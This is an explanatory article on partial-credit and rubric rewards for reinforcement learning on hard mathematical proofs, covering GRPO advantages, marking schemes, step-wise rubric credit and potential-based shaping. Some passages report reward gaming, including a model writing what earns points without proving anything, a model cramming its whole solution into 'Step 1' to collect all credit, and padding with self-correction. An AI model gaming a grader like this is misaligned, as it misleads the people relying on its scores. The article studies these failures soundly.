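# Partial-Credit Rewards for Hard Mathematical Proofs: Training Models on Problems They Rarely Solve

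## Why does a model learn nothing from problems it never solves?

Partial-credit rewards are used to train language models to write mathematical proofs. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely. The usual score is an *outcome reward*, which is one for a correct result and zero for anything else. If the model fails a problem every time, every attempt gets zero, so the update has no better attempts to make more likely. Partial-credit rewards give some of the reward to a failed attempt that reached a *milestone*, an intermediate result in a complete proof, such as a lemma, a bound or one of several cases.

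### Proofs and final answers

Much of the research uses problems from mathematical olympiads, which are contests for secondary-school students. In the best known, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems and, according to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, must give complete proofs. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, team leaders and the host's coordinators award each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, following marking schemes that the contest's jury has approved. Partial progress can earn some points, but only a complete and correct argument, called a *full solution*, earns all seven.

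Reinforcement learning first became established in mathematics on problems where a program can compare the model's final answer with a key. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why this check does not work for proofs. Many proof problems have no final answer. In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, contestants are given positive integers k and d and must prove that, for every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed d. Other problems have an answer, but giving it is much easier than proving it. In Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, contestants must find all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, which a contestant can find by trying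 small numbers. The hard part is ruling out every other pair.

Models sometimes reach right answers by wrong arguments, though how often varies widely. In *The Open Proof Corpus* by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience marked more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On problems from a final-answer benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. The drop was much larger in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), where xAI's Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed a check of the individual steps. One fault that *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) describes is proof by example, where a model checks a few cases and then asserts the general claim.

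Those figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. A correct final answer is still a poor basis for rewarding a proof, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid argument and training reinforces both.

So the reward has to come from a grader that reads the whole argument, such as the proof verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). A valid proof contains the right answer, but a model often reaches the right answer without a valid proof, so it succeeds less often under this stricter test. Successes on hard problems were already rare, and the stricter test makes them rarer.

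### The group-relative update

A common training algorithm for this kind of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of G attempts, which earn the rewards r_1, …, r_G. Each attempt then receives an *advantage*, its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

The update raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The same advantage applies to every token in the attempt, including detours and errors. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

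Suppose that one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16, so the success has an advantage of +0.9375 and each failure has −0.0625. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.242, gives roughly +3.87 and −0.26, so the division increases the weight of a rare success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) leaves the division out because the normalised advantage of a success is √((1−p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero.

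Neither version helps when all 16 attempts fail. The mean reward is then zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, even if some attempts were nearly correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that the same happens whenever all rewards in a group are equal, including when every attempt succeeds. That case does little harm because the model can already solve the problem. An *all-fail group* is more damaging because it occurs on the problems the model has yet to learn.

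The model learns nothing from the reward on these problems, but training can still change it. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty that pulls the model back towards a fixed earlier copy of itself. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this pull continues when every attempt in a group fails, with no reward to balance it, and that it can make the model drift or even unlearn on hard problems.

### The odds of an all-fail group

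If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all G attempts fail with probability (1−p)^G. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which under the same assumption is 1 − (1−p)^k. On a hard problem, pass@k is also the chance that a group of k attempts gives the model anything to learn from. The table gives both probabilities for groups of 16. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates the all-fail probability for the three highest success rates, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

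| Success probability of one attempt | Chance that all 16 fail | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 1.6% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.984. About 98 groups in 100 therefore give no signal, and the model has to write 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 attempts, before one of them contains a success. Even a group of 128 attempts would contain a success only about 12% of the time.

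A model with a success rate this low may still be able to do many of the steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the proof with probability 1/1024, or about 0.001. Its average outcome reward is then almost the same as that of a model that cannot do any of the steps. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, argue for partial credit mainly because an attempt can solve dozens of subproblems, fail at the last stretch and earn zero. In one simulated task they needed more than 12 million samples to see a single success. They also prove, for a simplified task of n steps that each succeed with probability p, that the signal-to-noise ratio of the outcome-reward update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so it falls exponentially as the number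 of steps grows.

Real proofs are less tidy than this. Many olympiad problems depend on one idea, and a model that never finds it may complete none of the later steps either. Its chance of solving the problem is then effectively zero, and there may be little partial progress to reward.

### How often it happens

Agrawal and colleagues counted the problems on which every attempt earned zero, before and after one pass through the training problems with GRPO. They used two small models from Alibaba, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. MATH and DAPO-MATH are collections of competition problems with final answers.

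| Model | Problems | Zero reward before training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

About four fifths of DAPO-MATH thus gave these models nothing to learn from, and an epoch of training barely changed that. These shares may be too high, however. In their main training runs, Agrawal and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem and cut them off at 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger. If the table reflects similar limits, some of the zeros come from attempts that were cut off before they finished, and Qu and colleagues warn that short limits make problems look harder than they are. But when Qu and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts of up to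 16,000 tokens at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, it still solved fewer than half of them even once. Similarly, Beliaev reports that GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts.

All these counts use final answers. On the same problems, a demand for valid proofs could only raise the share of zeros.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of all-fail problems in a training batch and the model's performance. This does not establish that all-fail problems harm training, since a weaker model fails more often on everything and the correlation would appear even if they did no damage.

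Whether a problem is "rarely solved" depends on the model as much as on the problem. At the 2025 IMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each announced a perfect score at that year's contest, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*). Systems at this level presumably produce few all-fail groups on olympiad problems, though they will still produce them on harder mathematics. The small models used in most published experiments still produce all-fail groups on olympiad problems.

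### What differing scores change

Many training recipes discard all-fail groups, but the model still never learns those problems. Qu and colleagues tested whether practice on easier problems would bring the hard ones within reach. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mix of 256 hard problems and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first, then levelled off below the result of training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of the update to keep improving the model where it already earns reward. A bonus for more random output did not make the hard problems solvable either. These results come from one small model, so they do not show that transfer from easy problems always fails, but they give a reason to look for a signal in the failed attempts themselves.

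Suppose a model fails the same problem four times. Two attempts contain nothing useful, one earns one point out of seven for a correct reduction, and one earns three because it also proves a key lemma. An outcome reward gives all four a zero. Partial credit gives them 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the mean is 1 and the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and +2. The update then favours the attempt with the lemma and discourages the two with nothing useful, although none solved the problem.

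Partial credit helps only when attempts receive different scores. If all four attempts had earned one point for the same easy reduction, every advantage would again be zero. The update also reinforces the whole three-point attempt, including whatever mistake kept it from being a full solution. And if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and the other three attempts score zero, the update reinforces an attempt that earned one point for a lemma as strongly as it would a full solution. The scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 7 both give advantages of about +1.73 for the best attempt and −0.58 for the others.

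Partial credit can therefore restore a training signal, but it may reward the wrong steps. Someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and a plausible lemma may play no part in any proof. It is also unclear whether rewarding milestones leads to full solutions or only to more milestones. Finally, a model might learn to write what earns points without getting any closer to a proof.

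## How does a marking scheme become a training reward?

A *marking scheme* lists, for one problem, the milestones that earn points and the faults that lose them. A language model writes the scheme from the problem and one or more *reference solutions* (solutions known to be correct). A grader, usually another model, then scores each attempt under the scheme. The training program divides the score by the maximum, so 3 points out of 7 become a reward of about 0.43. The group-relative update uses this reward like any other.

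The idea comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues proposed it for tasks where a program cannot easily check the answer. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for judging a response, and a marking scheme is one kind of rubric. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, describe how the method works: a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the results combine into one number for the whole response. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a general formula for such a reward:

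R = (w_1 m_1 + … + w_K m_K − B) / P

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and m_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. B is the total weight of the criteria that can only deduct points, such as avoiding a particular error, and P is the total weight of the others. If every criterion can only add points, B is zero and the reward is the share of available points the response earned. Olympiad schemes do not quite fit the formula because they also contain caps, which limit the total when an essential part of the proof is missing.

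### A worked example

Ma and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write marking schemes for the 145 contest problems in their ProofBench dataset, and their experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. One scheme is for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Let P be a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0, and let k be a positive integer smaller than n. Suppose that every polynomial of degree k that divides P has a zero coefficient. Contestants must prove that P has a nonreal root.

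The reference solution is a proof by contradiction, so assume that all the roots are real.

1. **Reduction.** It is enough to treat the case n = k + 1, because the product of any k + 1 of P's linear factors also satisfies the hypothesis.
2. **Pigeonhole step.** Write P = (x + r_1)…(x + r_n), and let P_i be the polynomial that remains when the factor x + r_i is removed. Each P_i has degree k, so it has a zero coefficient. Its first and last coefficients are not zero, which leaves n − 2 places for the zero. Since there are n such polynomials, two of them, say P_1 and P_2, must have a zero in the same place, the coefficient of xᵐ.
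3. **Consecutive zeros.** Let Q be the product of the other n − 2 factors, with coefficients b_0, b_1 and so on. Then P_1 = (x + r_2)Q and P_2 = (x + r_1)Q, so b_{m−1} + r_2 b_m = 0 and b_{m−1} + r_1 b_m = 0. Because r_1 and r_2 differ, b_m and b_{m−1} are both zero.
4. **Lemma.** A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. If it did, Rolle's theorem would give its derivatives distinct real roots too. But after enough differentiations the two zeros become the last two coefficients, which makes 0 a double root. Since the roots of Q are real and distinct, this is a contradiction.

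The scheme follows the same four steps:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduction to n = k + 1, or a complete proof for k = 1 | 1 |
| Pigeonhole step | 2 |
| Consecutive zeros | 2 |
| Lemma (1 point for a partial proof) | 2 |

An attempt scores at most 6 if it does not justify the reduction, at most 5 if its proof of the lemma is flawed, and at most 3 if it stops after the pigeonhole step. It loses one point for minor gaps. It earns no points for checking specific examples, merely stating theorems, or noting that the roots are nonzero.

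The caps often give the same score as adding up the checkpoint points. For example, the reduction and the pigeonhole step are worth 3 points together, which is also the cap for an attempt that stops there. The caps matter when an attempt earns points out of order. Suppose an attempt reaches the pigeonhole step and separately proves the lemma, but never connects the two. Its checkpoints add up to 5 points, but if the grader decides that the main argument stopped after the pigeonhole step, the cap lowers the score to 3.

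Four hypothetical attempts at this problem all fail. Attempt A tries two examples and quotes Rolle's theorem. Attempt B proves only the case k = 1. Attempt C completes the reduction and the pigeonhole step, then stops. Attempt D completes the first three steps but makes a mistake in the lemma. Its checkpoints add up to 6 points, including one for a partial proof of the lemma, but the cap for a flawed lemma lowers its score to 5.

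| Attempt | Score | Advantage under the scheme, in points | Advantage under an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| C | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |
| D | 5 | +2.75 | 0 |

The mean score is 2.25. Subtracting it from each score and dividing by 7 gives advantages of −0.32, −0.18, +0.11 and +0.39. All four attempts fail under the outcome reward, but the update under the marking scheme reinforces C and D.

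Partial credit also changes the update when one attempt succeeds. Suppose the group also includes a full solution, and the outcome reward gives it 7 points to match the marking scheme's scale. Under the outcome reward, the full solution has an advantage of +5.6 and each failure has −1.4. Under the marking scheme, the mean reward is 3.2, so the full solution has an advantage of +3.8 and D has +1.8. The update still favours the full solution most, but by a smaller margin, and it reinforces D, a failed attempt that the outcome reward would have discouraged.

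All of this assumes the grader can tell the attempts apart. Ma and colleagues tested this by having graders choose the best of 16 proofs that OpenAI's o3 had written for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs chosen by the scheme-based grader an average of 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The scheme-based grader also had the reference solutions and took the median of five runs, so the finer scale may not explain the whole gap. The experiment also tested only the choice among finished proofs, and a grader that does this well may still give poor rewards during training.

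### QED-Nano

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *POPE*, used marking schemes to train a 4-billion-parameter model. They collected about 5,000 proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and olympiads, and removed trivial problems and those with faulty solutions. To keep the test problems out of the training set, they excluded all 2025 contests and searched for near matches to their proof benchmarks.

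Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a scheme for each problem, with checkpoints, deductions and items that earn nothing. For a geometry problem, it wrote a separate chain of checkpoints for each of two approaches, so that an attempt could earn all 7 points by either route. In another problem, contestants count the pairs of grid paths that do not cross. The scheme gives one point for finding that there are 4,900 pairs in total, but only if the attempt also makes progress on the crossing pairs. A plain sum of points cannot express that condition.

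Qu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as the grader. They chose it by comparing the advantages it produced with those from a trusted set of grades. The advantages matter more than the scores because a grader that marks every attempt one point too high also raises the group's mean by one point, which leaves the update unchanged. Training is distorted when the grader marks only some attempts too high.

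The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. It then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem and no penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. Qu and colleagues call the 0–7 score an "outcome reward" because the grader gives it once, for the finished proof. It is also a partial-credit reward in the sense used here, because the grader gives points for milestones.

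The table gives the percentage of available points on two proof benchmarks, averaged over three runs, and the percentage of correct answers on IMO-AnswerBench.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but barely changed the IMO-ProofBench score, which imitation had already nearly doubled. One possible reason is that the model learned what ProofBench-style marking rewards, since the marking schemes used in training and the grader's instructions both followed the ProofBench method. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also rose by 10 points on final-answer problems, which involve no marking scheme.

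The imitation stage may also have limited the gains from reinforcement learning. It left the model writing extremely long outputs, and early in the second stage about 60% of attempts exceeded the length limit. Qu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning noticeably raised scores on both proof benchmarks in a separate run without the imitation stage.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from partial credit. The paper and its appendices contain no comparison run with an outcome reward. The second stage also added a technique called Reasoning Cache, in which the model repeatedly summarises its progress and continues from the summary, so the marking schemes were not the only change. The proof benchmarks also give partial credit, so a higher average could come from more full solutions or from more points on failed attempts.

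The choice of training problems leaves an even larger gap. Qu and colleagues removed problems that the original model solved at least 70% of the time and those on which no attempt succeeded, but they do not define success. Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, the documentation for a later version of the training environment, counts an attempt as correct only if it scores 7 out of 7, and attributes this rule to QED-Nano. If the filter used the same rule, it removed the problems on which an outcome reward fails. An outcome reward would also have worked on nearly all the remaining problems, since only 2–3% had no successful attempt in a group of 16. If a lower score counted as success, some problems that the model had never fully solved may have stayed in.

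The same documentation describes an option that weakens partial credit by turning every score from 1 to 5 into a 1. With this option, the four attempts at the polynomial problem would score 0, 1, 1 and 1. The update would still discourage A, but it would encourage B, C and D equally, even though D came much closer to a proof.

### From one score to credit for each step

A single score doesn't show how an attempt earned its points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different sets of met criteria can add up to the same reward. They use a statistical model from the theory of testing to give more weight to criteria that better distinguish strong attempts from weak ones. But each attempt still gets only one number. In the polynomial example, D's flawed lemma gets the same positive advantage as its correct steps, and B's valid proof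 for k = 1 gets a negative one.

Xie and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 1,000 solutions to final-answer problems by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and had another model judge each step. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. So about half the steps that a whole-attempt reward discourages in failed attempts are sound.

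Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR) gives each step its own credit. Its rubrics have three types of item. A "suggest" item is a reasoning step that a normal solution needs, much like a milestone. A "pitfall" is a likely mistake, and a "bonus" is an unusually good idea. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by solving each problem several times, comparing its correct and incorrect solutions, and listing what separated them. The dataset has 16,560 problems with an average of 7.5 items each, including one that checks the final answer.

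During training, the model has to write its solution in numbered steps. For each rubric item, a judge decides whether the attempt satisfied it and which step it belongs to. The suggest items share a budget of 0.8, so with three of them each is worth about 0.27. The bonus items share a budget of 1, and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1. Adding up the credit and penalties for step k of attempt i gives d_{k,i}. The advantage of each token in that step is then

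A = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r) + (d_{k,i} − mean of d_k) / (standard deviation of d_k)

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, where the reward r_i depends on the final answer and, with a small weight, on the format. The second term compares the step's credit with the credit for the same-numbered step in the other attempts at the problem. It is zero if every attempt earned the same credit for that step.

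In one training problem, for example, the model must find xy + 1/(xy), given that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Multiplying the two equations gives 12, and expanding the product gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy), so the answer is 10. The suggest items cover the multiplication, the expansion and the final subtraction, and the pitfall is a wrong expansion, especially one that omits the 2.

Suppose all four attempts in a group fail. Two omit the 2 and answer 12, while the other two expand correctly but then add 2 instead of subtracting it and answer 14. If all four also have the same format, the first term is zero. Every attempt earned the same credit for the multiplication, and none earned credit for the last step, so the second term is zero for both steps. For the expansion, two attempts earned 0.27 and two lost 1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 after normalisation. The update therefore encourages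 the correct expansion and discourages the wrong one. It does not discourage the later mistake of adding 2, because the rubric has no pitfall for it.

The comparison works only if steps with the same number contain the same work. If one attempt expands the product in step 2 and another does it in step 3, SRaR compares steps that do different things. The judge can also assign an item to the wrong step. In a check on 100 attempts, it chose the same step as human annotators 80.7% of the time.

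Xie and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on DAPO-MATH problems with different rewards, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is also the name of a variant of GRPO, used here with a reward for the final result only.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubrics as Rewards (one score per attempt) | 68.96 | 73.06 |
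| SRaR (credit for each step) | 72.53 | 75.81 |

A single rubric score raised the smaller model's DAPO result by only 1.7 points and the larger model's by 0.75. Giving credit to each step added a further 3.57 and 2.75 points. Its advantage over a single score was largest on problems that needed long solutions. When Xie and colleagues divided one olympiad benchmark into fifths by the length of the original model's responses, the advantage grew from 0.7 points in the shortest fifth to 13.4 in the longest.

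With only the suggest items, the smaller model averaged 71.39 under SRaR and 68.53 with a single score. Most of the benefit therefore remains when the rubric contains little more than milestones. Comparing each step across attempts matters much more than the choice of items. Without that comparison, the average fell to 56.76 because steps that were correct in every attempt still earned credit. The model learned to put its entire solution into "Step 1", which then received all the credit.

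There are also signs of better reasoning, though some of the evidence is thin. On the 30 problems of a 2025 contest, the smaller model reached a correct answer by entirely correct steps 14 times with SRaR and 10 times with a single rubric score. In a larger sample of 960 attempts, the model got stuck repeating or correcting itself in 26.5% of attempts with SRaR and 48.1% with the single score. Xie and colleagues attribute these loops to the single score, which they say rewards visible effort. But by the same measure, the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its attempts. Training with the single score did change the kind of loop, raising the number of self-correction phrases per attempt from 0.9 to 25.4.

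Xie and colleagues also argue that adding the rubric term separately removes the incentive to game the rubric. This claim seems too strong, because the rubric term still counts towards the total and is typically as large as the outcome term. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, each failure has an outcome term of about −0.38. A step in a failed attempt with a rubric term of +1 then totals about +0.62, so the update reinforces it. This is desirable when the step is correct, but the update equally reinforces a wrong step that the judge credits by mistake.

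None of these experiments tests SRaR on proofs. SRaR's first term depends on a final answer, which a program can check reliably. For a proof, a grader would have to supply both terms, so the grader's mistakes could affect the outcome reward as well as the credit for each step.

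## Can milestones be rewarded without changing the goal?

A marking scheme changes what training maximises. The best strategy under an outcome reward is the one that most often produces a full solution, which may differ from the one that collects the most points on average under a marking scheme.

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to a sparse reward to speed up learning. Its risks were known long before language models. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes early learning programs that were rewarded for entering a promising area and not penalised for leaving it, so going in and out repeatedly earned the most reward. The same problem would arise in mathematics if a model were rewarded every time it proved a lemma, even one it had already proved.

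### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids this problem. It uses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising a state s is. For a proof, the state is the problem together with everything the model has written so far, and the potential could be the number of points that this text has earned. When the model moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the usual one:

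F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally and F is the change in potential. A model that loops back to an earlier state then earns nothing from F over the loop, because the rises and falls in potential cancel.

If an attempt passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and s_3, the extra rewards with γ = 1 add up to

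(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + (Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) = Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. For an attempt of N steps and any γ, Grześ gives the general formula:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it cannot affect a comparison between attempts. The final potential Φ(s_N) depends on what the model wrote, so it can change which attempt scores higher. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other brings no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, their shaped totals are 110 and 1,000 (minus the same starting potential), so training favours the end state that brings no reward.

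His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, even at a length limit. The last step then subtracts all the potential the attempt has built up. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step is not enough, because the attempt would keep the potential of the state before that step.

With this correction, shaping changes the total reward of every attempt by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so the best strategy remains the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ranking of all strategies also stays the same. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A marking scheme full of mistakes could therefore slow learning if used as a potential, but it could not change which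 strategy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If designers know nothing about how a task works or what it rewards, only extra rewards of this form are certain to preserve the best strategies, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. Designers who know more may have other options, and for proofs they know that the original reward goes only to a full solution.

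### Why failed attempts still tie

The same correction removes the benefit of partial credit. For example, it does so for the four failed attempts at the polynomial problem, which scored 0, 1, 3 and 5 points under its marking scheme, if the potential is the score so far.

| Attempt | Rewards along the way | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | +1, +2 | −3 | 0 |
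| D | +1, +2, +2 | −5 | 0 |

All four totals are zero, so every advantage in the group is zero, as under the outcome reward. If a full solution were added to the group, the advantages would still match those of the outcome reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) likewise points out that when a task rewards only reaching a goal, all finite attempts that miss the goal get the same total, so a program cannot use the totals to determine which came closer.

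Shaping can still help algorithms that learn from each step separately. Q-learning, for example, estimates the future reward for every action in every state. Cipollone and colleagues cite a proof that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding the potential to its starting estimates, which gives the program a hint about which states to move toward. Standard GRPO can't use this hint because it keeps no such estimates and scores each attempt only by its total reward.

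Their own solution keeps the final potential and corrects the resulting bias afterwards. They train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns only from the original reward. They prove that the second learner converges to the best strategy for the original task, provided the algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a different strategy. GRPO learns from the model's own recent attempts, so the method does not carry over directly. The second learner also has nothing to learn from until the first reaches the goal.

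### Progressive point matching

*Progressive point matching* (PPM), the method of Fu and colleagues, also lets a failed attempt keep its final potential. To preserve the goal, it changes how points are counted so that a failed attempt always scores less than a full solution.

The method uses a language model to break one reference solution into n *reasoning points*, intermediate results that later steps can use without revisiting how the attempt obtained them. Two different proofs of the same lemma therefore reach the same point. The last point is the goal. The state s of an attempt is the set of points it has reached, and φ(s) is the number of the reference solution's points in that set, from 0 to n.

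During training, the model writes its attempts as usual, and a program cuts each one into segments. On mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues divide the token limit into four equal parts. After each segment, a judge model reads everything written so far and determines which points the attempt has reached. The reward for the segment is the increase in the count:

r_t = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

Since the state is a set, proving the same lemma twice adds nothing to the count. Trying an approach that fails doesn't lower the count either, because the model can always return to its last useful result.

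The number of points determines how closely the model has to follow the reference solution. If every token of the reference solution ended a new point, the method would come close to imitation. If the goal were the only point, the method would be the same as using the outcome reward. With a handful of points, the model can choose its own steps from one to the next.

The segment rewards add up to φ(s_T), the count at the end of the attempt. Fu and colleagues note that their formula matches potential-based shaping with γ = 1 until the attempt ends. If the attempt fails, their formula does not subtract its final potential. Failed attempts with different final counts therefore receive different total rewards, but those totals still include the term that Grześ had to remove.

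A simple problem shows the danger. Suppose the model has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n, and the reference solution has four points:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. The product is divisible by 2, because it contains two consecutive integers.
3. It is divisible by 3, because it contains three consecutive integers.
4. It is therefore divisible by 6, which completes the proof.

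One attempt instead checks the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6 and finds that n³ − n is divisible by 6 in every case. This is a full solution, but it contains only point 4 of the four points, so its count is 1. Another attempt proves points 1 to 3 and then hits the length limit, so its count is 3. In a group of these two attempts, the advantages are −1 and +1, so the update discourages the only valid proof.

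To prevent this, Fu and colleagues add a graph of prerequisites, with an arrow from each point to the points that build directly on it. Here the arrows run from 1 to both 2 and 3, and from each of those to 4. A point counts as reached if the attempt contains it, or if all the points that build on it count as reached. An attempt that reaches point 4 therefore also gets credit for points 2 and 3, and through them for point 1.

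| Attempt | Points it contains | Count without the rule | Count with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all six remainders | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Factors, proves divisibility by 2 and 3, stops | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proves divisibility by 2 and 3 without factoring, stops | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Proves divisibility by 2 without factoring, stops | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The full solution now scores 4 and the unfinished attempt scores 3. The rule also helps some failed attempts that take a different route. The third attempt in the table skips the factorisation but gets the point for it, because it proves everything that builds on it. The last attempt doesn't get that point, because point 3 also builds on the factorisation and the attempt hasn't proved point 3.

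Removing the rule during training lowered the model's later success rate on a set of very hard final-answer problems from 3.5% to 2.1% when the training limit was 4,096 tokens, but made almost no difference when the limit was 8,192.

The rule guarantees the top score for a full solution only if reaching the goal gives credit for every other point. But a language model draws the graph, and it is instructed not to let a final answer make specific derivations, constructions, case analyses or impossibility arguments obsolete. This seems a sensible precaution against guessed answers, but it could leave the remainder proof with only one point. Even in the instructions' sample graph, reaching the last of the ten points gives credit for only nine, the same score as an attempt that satisfies the first nine but never reaches a conclusion.

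Proofs raise another difficulty, because the question already states the conclusion. If the goal point only required stating the conclusion, a model could earn every point by writing "so n³ − n is divisible by 6". The goal point therefore has to depend on a grader judging the whole proof complete and correct. Fu and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they trained on tasks with checkable answers and removed proof-like problems from one of their datasets.

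### Proposition 4.1 and imperfect strategies

Fu and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that if the graph works as intended and some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, exactly the same strategies are best under the PPM reward as under the outcome reward.

The segment rewards add up to φ(s_T), which is at most n. Under the prerequisite rule, the sum equals n exactly when the attempt reaches the goal. A strategy can therefore average n points only if it solves the problem every time, which also earns it the highest possible outcome reward.

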